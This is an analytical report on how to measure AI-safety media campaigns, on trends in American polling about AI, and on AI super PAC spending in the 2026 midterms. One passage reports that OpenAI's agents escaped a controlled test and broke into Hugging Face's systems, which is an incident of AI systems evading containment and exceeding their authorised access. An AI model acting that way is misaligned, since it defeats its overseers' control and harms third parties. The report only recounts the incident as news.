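The highest result is 200 times the lowest, although the film, its views and its cost are the same throughout. Most of that difference comes from the weight, which is the hardest factor to check. The cost is also uncertain. Trazzi thinks Shepherd spent less than $20,000, not counting her own time. Halving the cost would double every figure in the table.

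### Minutes are not actions

YouTube shows creators how long people watched, but not whether they understood the video or acted on it. Trazzi's best example of the difference is a video by a small channel called Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their representatives using ControlAI's online tool. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. A collaboration between ControlAI and Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but, according to Trazzi, led to fewer emails. He thinks the smaller video did better because it was entirely about sending an email, rather than about AI risk in general with a link underneath.

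Some viewers probably sent several emails. ControlAI's overall figures work out at about five messages per person. At that rate, the 2,000 emails came from around 400 people, or one person for every 200 views. Counting the people who sent emails is still much more useful than counting the minutes they watched, but it would miss anyone who saw the Rational Animations video and changed career three years later.

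Dickens objected that the formula counts every minute equally, when the hundredth minute somebody watches probably matters far less than the first. Another reader said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice but said he would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million people watched it. The formula would already favour the hour at 3.4 million viewers, so his answer allows for later minutes being worth somewhat less. He thinks the drop is small, and asked Dickens when he had ever taken action because of a video lasting a minute or less.

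Spartz supported him by noting that sponsors pay 10 to 100 times as much per view for long videos as for short ones, presumably because viewers of long videos are more likely to buy something. These prices are better evidence than intuition, but buying a product isn't much like writing to a senator, and part of the difference must come from long videos having more time for advertisements. Another commenter defended short clips, saying they reach people who have never heard of the danger and lead recommendation systems to show them more about it. He suspected that long podcasts mostly reach people who already agree.

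The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory proposed counting changed minds instead, which is closer to what campaigners want to know. His group estimated that its media work had persuaded about 1.8 million people. It multiplied its audience by 22%, the share of survey participants who lastingly changed their view after seeing such material. But he based the audience figure mostly on newspaper circulation, which he says may overstate it, and many people who buy a newspaper never read a particular article. The 22% also comes from people whom researchers had asked to read or watch the material.

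### Who is watching

When Trazzi rated his own work, he gave The Inside View 2.7 instead of 0.2 and his TikTok clips 1 instead of 0.1. He had an obvious interest in higher scores, but he also had evidence that Abramovitch lacked, including that 88% of his TikTok audience was over 25. Abramovitch replied that he had always wanted people to copy his spreadsheet and enter their own weights. Chen said they were more confident about the ranking of the channels than about what a quality-adjusted minute is worth.

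Miles' high audience score came largely from an informal survey. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at a San Francisco venue and a regular social event, to name AI safety YouTubers. Everyone mentioned Miles, and three people said they worked in AI safety because of him. Abramovitch concedes that the sample leans towards people in San Francisco and AI safety, but he particularly wants to reach young people with technical talent.

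That makes sense for recruiting researchers but much less for measuring public awareness, because Theusch, the truck driver, has as many votes as a computer science student. Abramovitch and Chen considered a rough income-based measure that would count an average American about seven times as much as an average person in the world. Anyone who wants to influence American elections should probably give all American voters similar weights, with more for those in closely contested seats.

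Chen and Abramovitch disagreed about whether to include Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Chen was in favor because its fans include heads of state and heads of very large companies. Abramovitch left it out because few of its episodes are about AI safety and nobody he surveyed had named Patel. A reader suggested including the podcast and using the weights to account for the problem, which seems better.

But the weights can't really measure how much a few powerful viewers matter. If the president were weighted as a billion ordinary people, six seconds of his attention would count for more than the 84 million minutes people have spent watching AI in Context's most popular video. That might be true if those six seconds changed his mind, but nobody could know it from viewing figures, and the result would depend entirely on a made-up weight.

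### Bought views

Some creators pay YouTube to show their videos to more people. Trazzi says he can often tell, because a podcast may have 20,000 views but only 50 likes, while a video that people found for themselves would have 20 to 40 times as many likes. Abramovitch sees no problem with this, since the spending is included in the channel's costs and an advertisement may reach someone who would never have found the video. Chen agreed that such viewers are usually less interested, and questioned how much less they should count.

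Their answer works when a creator supplies real viewing times, but not when the method assumes that everyone watched a third of the video. By Abramovitch's own figures, a promoted view costs about 3 cents and gets 15 seconds of attention. If the video is an hour-long podcast, the method counts those 15 seconds as 20 minutes, so a dollar appears to buy 667 minutes instead of 8. A channel could therefore beat nearly all its rivals by paying for viewers who leave almost immediately.

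### Two videos from 80,000 Hours

The most detailed figures from any producer come from 80,000 Hours, the career-advice charity, which started AI in Context in 2025. The first long AI in Context video dramatised *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies soon lose control of AI systems. The next was about the day Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler". The figures below are the charity's own, from December 2025, except those in the last row, which are derived from the others.

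| | *AI 2027* video | "MechaHitler" video |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.9 million | 2.7 million |
| Hours watched | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
| Average share watched | 29% | 35% |
| New subscribers | About 197,000 | About 50,000 |
| Cost, including staff time | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Unweighted minutes per dollar | 525 | 144 |

The charity had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views for the first video. In the discussion of Abramovitch's ranking, a member of its team warned that one big success was a poor guide to the next video. The second video cost slightly more and bought about a quarter as much viewing per dollar, though it was still a hit by normal standards. Funders who hear only about the hits will overestimate what their money can buy.

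Staff time also makes the cost uncertain. Abramovitch recorded $126,000 for the *AI 2027* video, and the charity later put it at about $160,000. Nearly all the difference came from how the charity valued its employees' work. The charity also announced the video in a newsletter to 500,000 people, a mailing list that someone starting a channel with the same budget would not have.

About 363,000 people liked the first video and 35,000 commented on it. Hank Green, one of YouTube's best-known science presenters, told his followers to watch the second video twice. The team saw no clear jump in views afterwards, although many new subscribers said he had sent them. The team doesn't have good data on who watched or whether they behaved differently later, and says it still isn't sure what it wants viewers to do.

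80,000 Hours has also tried to compare video with its website, and thinks an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the site. Viewers are less likely to be the people it wants to reach, and they probably pay less attention, but most would never have come across its work otherwise. On those estimates, the *AI 2027* video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. The charity says even the high figure compares well with its other programmes. The estimates are judgements, though, and an hour of reading is only a proxy for what readers go on to do.

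### A small show with one large donor

*Doom Debates* is much smaller. Its fundraising page, *Humanity's forum for high-quality discourse about AI extinction risk* (last updated by Liron Shapira in September 2026), reports more than 20,000 hours of YouTube viewing and 10,000 podcast downloads a month. Shapira takes no pay, and the show spends $150,000 a year on production, including the producer's $120,000 salary.

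That comes to roughly 96 minutes of YouTube viewing per dollar, not counting podcast listeners. With a hypothetical salary of $100,000 a year for Shapira, it would fall to about 58. Both figures are well below those for the two AI in Context videos. Shapira argues that a new show always looks expensive in its early years because it is spending money to build a future audience. He expects his audience to grow 10- to 100-fold within one to three years. Abramovitch refused to count future growth for anyone, because every creator would predict plenty of it. Both arguments are reasonable, and a funder could settle the disagreement by checking the show's audience again in a year.

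Viewers have donated more than $250,000 to Doom Debates, but $200,000 of it came from one person. Earlier in 2026, *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?* (Shapira, 2026) put the largest donor's contribution at $150,000. Advertising and subscriptions together bring in about $10,000 a year. The show had enough money to last until the end of 2026, so its future may depend more on one person's generosity than on the size of its audience.

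Shapira measures success partly by who takes part. He wants people to see experts and famous guests treating extinction as a serious subject, and he has interviewed a Nobel laureate, Michael Levitt. He also points to Destiny, a popular political streamer, who raised his estimate of the danger. If someone with a large following changes their mind, that could matter more than thousands of ordinary views, but Destiny is a single example that the show chose to publicise.

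### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at Sundance on 27 January 2026 and opened in American cinemas on 27 March. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, asks what AI will mean for the child he and his wife are expecting. More than 40 people appear in the film, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to LiFO's *Το The AI Doc βγαίνει στις αίθουσες και βάζει τους ισχυρότερους ανθρώπους* (2026), a Greek report that relays American coverage. Variety's critic called it frightening but necessary, while the New York Times's critic found it often interesting but more confusing than clarifying.

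Tristan Harris, who appears in the film, told Shapira that it was meant for a mass audience, including people in Kentucky, Louisiana and Kansas who find the subject too technical. The film grossed about $1.3 million at the box office. At an assumed $12 a ticket, around 110,000 people saw it, for a total of about 11 million minutes if they all stayed for the full 104 minutes. The *AI 2027* video had more than seven times as much total viewing time, but the film's figure excludes anyone who watched at home. *The Social Dilemma*, an earlier documentary featuring Harris, reached 100 million people through Netflix, according to Shapira.

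Viewers can sign a demand for a say in decisions about AI on the film's campaign website. Shapira pressed his guests on what a worried viewer should do, and said he wanted people to support a way to shut off dangerous AI development. Harris agreed, but asked what that would look like in practice. The guests offered only personal evidence that the film works. Ted Tremper, one of its producers, said he watched it with his father, who leaned forward, said "Wow" and, in Tremper's view, fully understood. However, a producer's father is likely to be a sympathetic viewer.

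### How to measure an effect

To find out what a film changes, researchers need to compare people who could see it with similar people who couldn't. A distributor could help by pairing similar cities and tossing a coin to decide which city in each pair gets the film six weeks before the other. During those weeks, researchers would survey people in both cities and ask legislators' offices how many letters about AI they had received from each. A national event such as the attack on Hugging Face would affect both cities, so it wouldn't distort the comparison much. Clips and reviews would still reach the cities without the film, which would make its effect look smaller than it was.

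Economists have used a similar comparison for television. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan studied American towns whose cable companies had added Fox News at different times, and reported in 2007 that the Republican vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns where the channel was available. Because the towns had not been assigned at random, they had to check carefully that voting trends had been similar beforehand. Random assignment would remove most of that difficulty.

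Online videos are available everywhere at once, so random encouragement suits them better. Suppose, with invented figures, that researchers recruit 20,000 adults, send a random half of them a link to a video and offer that half a small reward for watching it. In the invited group 35% watch it, compared with 5% of the others. Two months later, 0.9% of the invited group have written to a legislator, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The invitation raised viewing by 30 percentage points and letter-writing by 0.3 points, so watching raised letter-writing by about one point among people who watched because of the invitation.

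Researchers must compare everyone they invited, including people who never watched, with everyone they didn't invite, because otherwise people would again be choosing their own group. They also have to assume that the invitation itself doesn't prompt anyone to write.

Alan Gerber, Dean Karlan and Daniel Bergan ran an experiment of this kind with newspapers before Virginia's 2005 election for governor. They gave randomly chosen households free subscriptions, and people who received the Washington Post were about eight percentage points more likely to vote for the Democrat than people who received no paper. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of *The AI Doc*, AI in Context or *Doom Debates*.

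A cheaper first step would be to give every video its own link, so that groups such as ControlAI could count the emails each video brings in. This would show which videos people act on, though some of those people would have written anyway. It is too late to stagger the cinema release of *The AI Doc*, but researchers could still offer randomly chosen people a free way to watch it.

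## Did campaigns or events raise concern in 2025 and 2026?

The best available evidence comes from polls that repeat a question in the same words, because nobody randomly assigned Americans to see *The AI Doc* or to hear about the attack on Hugging Face. Americans clearly grew more worried about AI and jobs between 2025 and 2026. Poll results conflict on whether people became more worried about AI in general, and none of the main poll series includes a question about extinction.

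### Polls that repeat a question

The longest series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports on a yearly survey with Bentley University about whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac University asks the same about people's day-to-day lives. Since March 2026, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos have asked what impact AI is having on society. Ipsos (2026) published the May results, and The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent* gives the August and September results.

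| Series | What it measures | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 38% (December 2022), 52% (2023), 51% (2024), 50% (June 2025), 52% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in their own daily life | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
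| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the United States over ten years | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Negative impact on society today | 35% (May 2026), 36% (August), 39% (September) |

The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has hardly changed since. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and campaigners published the pause letter and the extinction statement the following spring, so the effects of the product and the campaigns are hard to separate. Concern may also have deepened since then, because people who were already more concerned than excited could become much more frightened without changing their answer.

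Quinnipiac's 11-point rise is too large to be sampling error. Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* gives a margin of error of 3.3 points for the March 2026 poll. If the 2025 poll had the same margin, the difference between the two would have a margin of about 4.7 points. But Quinnipiac has only two results, and the first comes from the year of Gallup's lowest figure. Gallup's series suggests that concern had eased by 2025 and then returned to its 2023 level, so Quinnipiac's rise could be a recovery rather than a new high. The share who gave no opinion also fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion.

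Expectations about AI's effect on jobs worsened in all three poll series that measure them. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's polls, from 73% to 79% in a year in Gallup's, and from 56% to 70% in eleven months in Quinnipiac's. Quinnipiac also found that 30% of workers worried about AI making their own work obsolete, up from 21% in 2025 and 24% in 2023.

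There is no comparable series of polls on extinction. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023), published about two weeks before the extinction statement, reports that 61% thought AI could threaten civilisation. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reports that 67% expected AI to have unpredictable consequences that people could not control. In September 2026, Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The three questions are different, and differences in wording alone can easily produce gaps of this size, so the figures are not good evidence of a steady rise.

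### Is the September rise real?

The Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September came soon after the strongest warnings of the year, so its three-point rise since August looks like evidence that they worked. Sampling error could explain it, though. The September poll covered 1,277 adults. Ipsos (2026) describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,505 adults from 29 July to 3 August, with a design effect of 1.07, which is a correction for the weighting of the answers. If the August figure came from that poll, and the correction was the same in September:

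Standard error = √(1.07 × (0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 4,505)) = 0.016

Margin on the difference = 1.96 × 0.016 = about 3.1 points

A three-point rise falls just inside that margin. If the August figure came instead from a smaller poll of about 1,270 people, closer in size to the May and September polls, the margin grows to 3.9 points. Rounding adds more doubt, since a published difference of three points could be anything from two to four.

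The rise since May is four points, with a margin of error of about 3.9, so it is only just statistically significant. A rise this large is also more likely to appear by chance if someone compares September with several earlier months and picks the largest gap. Opinion probably worsened a little, but it may not have changed.

The question is also a poor test of warnings about the future because it is about AI's impact today. Someone could start to fear extinction in September and still think AI has done society no harm so far. The Straits Times reports that 39% saw a negative impact, 11% saw a positive one, and the others were unsure or gave no answer. But in May, respondents could choose "mix of positive and negative", and 54% did. If Ipsos kept that option, most of the remaining half had mixed feelings.

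### Priority rose from a low base

People can worry more about AI without making it a priority. Blue Rose Research (2026) found early in the year that AI ranked low but was gaining importance faster than any other issue. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported, based on the same firm's polling, that AI was a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. These findings are compatible, since AI can outrank all three and still be far from the top.

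Echelon Insights (2026) asked voters in June to name the country's two biggest issues. Only 1% put AI first and 3% put it second, a total of 4%, compared with 2% for abortion, 6% for the environment and climate change, and 46% for the cost of living. The May Reuters/Ipsos poll cannot be used to judge which firm is more accurate, because its list of problems did not include AI.

### What happened, and when

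The table sets the main events and campaigns beside the repeated polls taken before and after them.

| When | What happened | Change in the polls on either side |
|---|---|---|
| March–May 2023 | Pause letter and extinction statement | Pew: +14 |
| August 2025 | Coverage of suicides linked to chatbots | Pew: +2; Quinnipiac: +11 |
| September–October 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*; statement calling for a ban on superintelligence | Same polls as for August 2025 |
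| First half of 2026 | Disputes over data centres | Annenberg: −3 |
| July–August 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face and its disclosure | Reuters/Ipsos, May to August: +1 |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation; company leaders' calls to slow down | Reuters/Ipsos, August to September: +3 |

The suicide coverage, the book and the superintelligence statement all came between two polls taken a year apart, so comparing the polls can't separate their effects. Quinnipiac finished the second poll in mid-March 2026, before *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas and four months before the attack on Hugging Face, so neither can explain the 11-point rise.

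Data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI, gave many people a local reason to dislike it. By March, according to Birnbaum, communities across the US were protesting against them, and 65% of Americans opposed one in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. In May, Ipsos found that 69% had heard at least a little about the debate. But people can object to a data centre's noise and electricity use whatever they think of AI. Annenberg reported a sharp rise in opposition to local data centres but no worsening in expectations of AI's overall impact.

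The attack on Hugging Face became public in stages. OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and at first neither company knew. According to OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. That report and METR's review, the fullest accounts, did not come out until 26 August.

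Most participants in Engagious' August discussion groups did not know about the attack, so news of it can't have changed their minds. The groups aren't a representative sample, but they suggest that most of the public had not yet heard about it when Reuters/Ipsos recorded its one-point change.

September's warnings spread much faster. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic early in the month over the danger of extinction, and on 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. The Straits Times reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news of companies' calls for a slowdown and more oversight, and that 55% thought slowing down would be good while 13% thought it would be bad.

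If the three-point rise was real and came entirely from people who had followed that news, a net 4% or so of them changed their answer. That would be a modest effect for such dramatic warnings. Support for a slowdown may not have changed much either, since nearly the same share of people said AI was moving too fast in Pew's February poll and AP-NORC's late September poll.

### What people searched for

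Search records cover far more dates than polls do. Trippenbach and colleagues used Google Trends to compare worldwide searches for "AI extinction", "AI suicide" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, then fell back. The British government's international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November had little effect on these searches.

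Searches for "AI suicide" rose three times, each after news coverage of a death: in April 2023 (a Belgian man), October 2024 (14-year-old Sewell Setzer) and August 2025 (Adam Raine). Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until the coverage of Raine's death, when they rose too. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a death people can picture raised interest in regulation more than several years of warnings about extinction.

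Their chart is good evidence that the 2023 statements did not create lasting curiosity about extinction. It is weaker evidence that coverage of suicides raised interest in regulation. The first two deaths had no visible effect on searches for AI regulation, so something else about August 2025 must have mattered, perhaps the lawsuit or the amount of coverage. Leading the Future, the industry's network of super PACs, also launched that month, which gave people another reason to look up AI regulation. The chart ends a few weeks later, too soon to show whether the interest lasted.

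A smaller rise in searches for "AI extinction" in August 2025 is harder to explain. Trippenbach and colleagues treat it as a side effect of the suicide coverage, but they date the rise to mid-August and the coverage to the end of the month. If both dates are right, the coverage can't have started the rise.

Google Trends also shows relative numbers, so "near zero" is easy to misread. It sets the highest point on a chart at 100 and scales everything else to match. In an invented example, searches for one phrase peak at 100,000 a week while searches for another rise from 500 to 2,000. Searches for the second phrase have quadrupled, but on the chart they rise only from 0.5 to 2. A worried person might also type "will AI kill us" without using the word "extinction". Trippenbach and colleagues themselves warn that searches are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political action.

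### Four explanations

Direct experience is the simplest explanation, because Americans were using AI much more. Quinnipiac found in March 2026 that 51% had used it to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. But the share who trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time barely changed, from 22% to 21%, which suggests that wrong answers were not putting users off. The share who felt that AI affected their daily life a lot stayed at 21%.

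Other kinds of experience may matter more than wrong answers. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%, and many parents and students have seen how chatbots affect homework. An earlier repeated University of South Carolina survey found that negative views of AI's impact had risen from 22% to 28%, which its researchers attributed partly to fears of false information. People may see false information in their own feeds, but they also read about it in the news.

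Economic worry fits the timing better than the other explanations, since expectations about jobs worsened in all three series before the September warnings. It also fits the differences between people. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University (2025) found that 59% of people in households earning less than $50,000 expected AI to do them more harm than good, compared with 30% in households earning more than $200,000. The wider pessimism that CBS News found among people who expect AI to take jobs also supports this explanation. In The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026), Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, says she recently lost her job writing letters to officials and suspects AI had something to do with it.

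But fear for jobs doesn't always raise concern about AI as a whole. In Pew's surveys, the share of people expecting fewer jobs rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, while the share more concerned than excited rose by one point. The link CBS found could also run in the other direction, because people who already dislike AI may be more willing to believe that it will take jobs.

Events explain the pattern of searches better than they explain the polls. The attack and the resignation came too late to affect most of the poll series, and the change in the one that covers them could be due to chance. The suicide coverage was timed such that it may have contributed to Quinnipiac's rise, but no repeated poll took place just before and just after it.

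Campaigns are the explanation with the least direct support. Pew's figure stayed flat through three years of books, statements and videos about extinction. Audience size is also a problem. An 11-point change among roughly 270 million American adults means about 30 million people, while AI in Context's video on *AI 2027* had 8.9 million views worldwide. Even if every view had come from a different American who then turned against AI, the video would account for less than a third of the change. Campaigners may have had more influence indirectly, by persuading journalists and politicians who reach far more people.

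General pessimism might explain some of the change instead. In May 2026, 65% of Americans told Ipsos that the country was on the wrong track, and the same share called the economy weak. People in that mood may well give negative answers about most things a pollster asks about, including a new technology sold by rich companies.

### Why the causes are hard to separate

Most people learned of these events from the media, and campaigners had often already influenced how they would interpret them. Someone who has heard for two years that AI systems might escape human control will probably see the attack on Hugging Face as confirmation, while someone new to the argument may see an ordinary computer break-in. Engagious' two rounds of discussions suggest that the attack may also have made old warnings more believable.

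When two causes strengthen each other, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Suppose an incident and a campaign would each raise concern by one point alone, but together they raise it by six. A campaigner could claim five of the six points, because concern would have risen by only one without the campaign. A journalist who broke the story of the incident could claim five for the same reason.

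Some of what happened in September belongs in more than one category. Coxon's resignation was an event, but he used it to issue a warning. Amodei's call to slow down was news because of who he was. Birnbaum notes that Amodei had warned earlier in the year of an "unusually painful" disruption to the job market. If someone who read that warning now fears for her job, her answer could count as evidence for economic worry or for the effect of warnings.

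Differences between age groups don't help much in explaining why concern rose. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, the largest rise in any age group, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Many young people use AI often, are looking for a first job and get their news from social media, so every explanation predicts that their views would change.

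### What evidence would separate them

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help most. Pew and Ipsos already recruit standing panels, so they could ask panellists every month about AI, their work and what they had recently heard. If people became more worried about AI only after losing work or seeing colleagues lose it, that would support the economic explanation. If they became worried about AI first and feared for jobs later, the fear for jobs would look more like a result of that worry than its cause. Asking about one other technology as well would show how much of the change was general pessimism.

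A daily survey could isolate the effect of a sudden event. Coxon's resignation surprised nearly everyone outside Anthropic, so people who answered the day before it should have resembled those who answered the day after, except that the second group could have heard the news. Researchers would need to check that the two groups were similar and continue the survey for several weeks in case the effect faded. This method works much less well for data centres or layoffs, which build up over months. For those, researchers could compare places that got a data centre or lost jobs early with similar places where this happened later.

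To measure how events and campaigns combine to raise concern, researchers could randomly divide people who haven't heard of an incident into four groups. One would read a plain account of it, another a campaigner's general warning about losing control of AI, a third both, and the fourth something unrelated. If the third group's concern rose by more than the first two groups' increases added together, the warning would have made the incident more frightening. They would have to work quickly, because after a few weeks of heavy coverage too few people might still be unaware of the incident.

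## Has public concern changed elections and laws?

Americans elected a new Congress on 3 November 2026, about two months after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Democrats won both chambers, and voters in dozens of places restricted data centres. But California and New York had already passed their laws on the most advanced AI models in 2025, before Coxon's resignation and the attack on Hugging Face. Congress has passed no comparable law.

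### What the election money bought

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence AI policy through the congressional races. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also one of its biggest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic gave millions more to a related non-profit on condition that it did not spend the money on elections.

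Both budgets therefore reflect what rich people in the industry want rather than how worried the public is. Molly White, a researcher who tracks the spending, told WYSU (2026), a public radio station, that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

NDTV Profit published the two networks' results a few days after the election.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
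|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41 |
| Success rate | 59% | 85% |

Two of Leading the Future's races were too close to call at that point. In one of them, Mississippi Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has since lost, according to CBS News' *Democrat Scott Colom wins Mississippi 2026 Senate race, flipping seat in upset* (2026). Leading the Future's final rate will be 85% or 88%, depending on the other race.

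The spending totals are less certain. The networks' figures add up to about $117 million, but Stan, citing White's tracker, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on House and Senate races. The larger total probably includes spending on other races. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the Republican candidate for governor of Florida.

Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money did more, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose a hypothetical super PAC supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect about 43 wins out of 48, a success rate of about 90%, even if its money changes nothing. To measure Leading the Future's influence, we would need to know how many of its winning candidates would have lost without its support.

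White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated safe races from competitive ones in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for Leading the Future. All 74 of Fairshake's clear or likely favourites won, but only 10 of its 18 candidates in competitive races did. A spokesman had advertised a success rate of about 92%.

Public First backed fewer candidates than its rival. Several of its Republicans lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, but many Republicans lost that night regardless of who paid for their advertisements. Public First's 59% win rate is therefore no better a measure of influence than its rival's 85%.

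A donation to a sure winner might still make a legislator friendlier to the donor, but Leading the Future can't count on that. Byron Donalds, the Florida candidate, won and then endorsed the kind of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, said after the election that AI "could also destroy our kids" and called for federal guardrails.

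The networks mostly avoided contested general election races, which could have tested their influence. Sledge found in late October that these races had received only 5% of the networks' direct spending. The main exception came in the final weeks, when two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

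Even a competitive race may be weak evidence of voters' views on AI if the advertisements don't mention it. During the Illinois primaries in March, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs ran television advertisements that only occasionally alluded to their industries, Fortune (2026) reported. The advertisements mostly promised to fight Trump and support liberal policies.

### Three authors of AI laws

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models. In November 2025, Leading the Future made him its first target when he was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He was far behind the leading candidates at the time, according to *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025). By the June primary, Leading the Future had spent about $8 million against him and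 Public First had spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future could reasonably claim that other legislators will now hesitate to write such a law. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry spent $8 million without getting an opponent of regulation. Although Bores lost, Public First's $15 million may have helped him rise from well back in the field to second place, as may the publicity from the attacks. He said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

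Leading the Future also lost some support because of the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned donation of another $25 million, and the network's only named Democratic donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had written AI laws in California and Colorado, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. Wiener ran in San Francisco, where a Democrat was certain to win. Rutinel had a harder race against Gabe Evans, a Republican incumbent. He made his record on AI central to his campaign, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). His win shows that a candidate known for regulating AI can take a seat from the other party, at least in a very good year for the candidate's own party.

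The three men had regulated different dangers. Bores and Wiener wrote laws about catastrophes that the most advanced models might cause. Colorado's 2024 law mainly targeted discrimination by AI systems that help decide things like who gets a job or a loan. Rutinel's win is therefore better evidence for campaigning on present harms than for campaigning on extinction. Bores' defeat is weak evidence against either, since the man who beat him made similar promises.

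### One question about two subjects

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The question covered two subjects at once and let voters give the same answer about every other issue, so the result can't be compared directly with the June finding that very few people put the issue among their top two.

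Campaigners can't tell from the 56% figure how many people voted on AI safety. Voters might have called AI and data centres a major factor because their electricity bills had gone up, because they feared for their jobs or because they had heard that AI could kill everyone. Others might have given the same answer because they wanted more data centres built.

Some journalists left out AI when they reported answers to a question about both AI and data centres. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% called data centres "crucial" and 33% called them a "major" factor. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) also presented the result as being about data centres. Most voters may have had data centres in mind, but an advocate of AI safety could just as easily leave them out and present the result as being about AI.

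The parties differ far more on data centres than on AI safety. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (sceptical of AI) to 5 (strongly in favour). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Voters could usually oppose data centres by voting Democratic, but those worried about losing control of AI would often have found little difference between the parties.

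AI also looked much less important when people had to choose between issues. The Cato Institute (2026), a think tank that generally opposes regulation, reported an October poll in which less than 1% of the electorate considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Voters polled by Gallup ranked them tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change. In several of NBC's exit polls, AI came last, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption.

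### The swing to the Democrats

Democrats gained at least eight Senate seats, and voters who called AI and data centres an important factor were more likely to vote for them. Some may have changed their vote because of AI, but others had probably already chosen the Democrat and then agreed that one of the party's main complaints was important. Pollsters question people only once in an exit poll, after they have voted, so the results can't separate the two groups.

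Leading the Future backed the Republican Senate candidates in South Carolina and Mississippi, and both candidates lost, although Trump had won both states easily. Andrews made data centres a large part of her campaign in South Carolina, while Scott Colom campaigned in Mississippi on the cost of living and health care, according to CBS News, which also cites an unpopular war in Iran as a factor. Democrats could evidently win a very Republican state without campaigning about data centres, so although Andrews' attacks may have helped her, we can't tell from her win alone.

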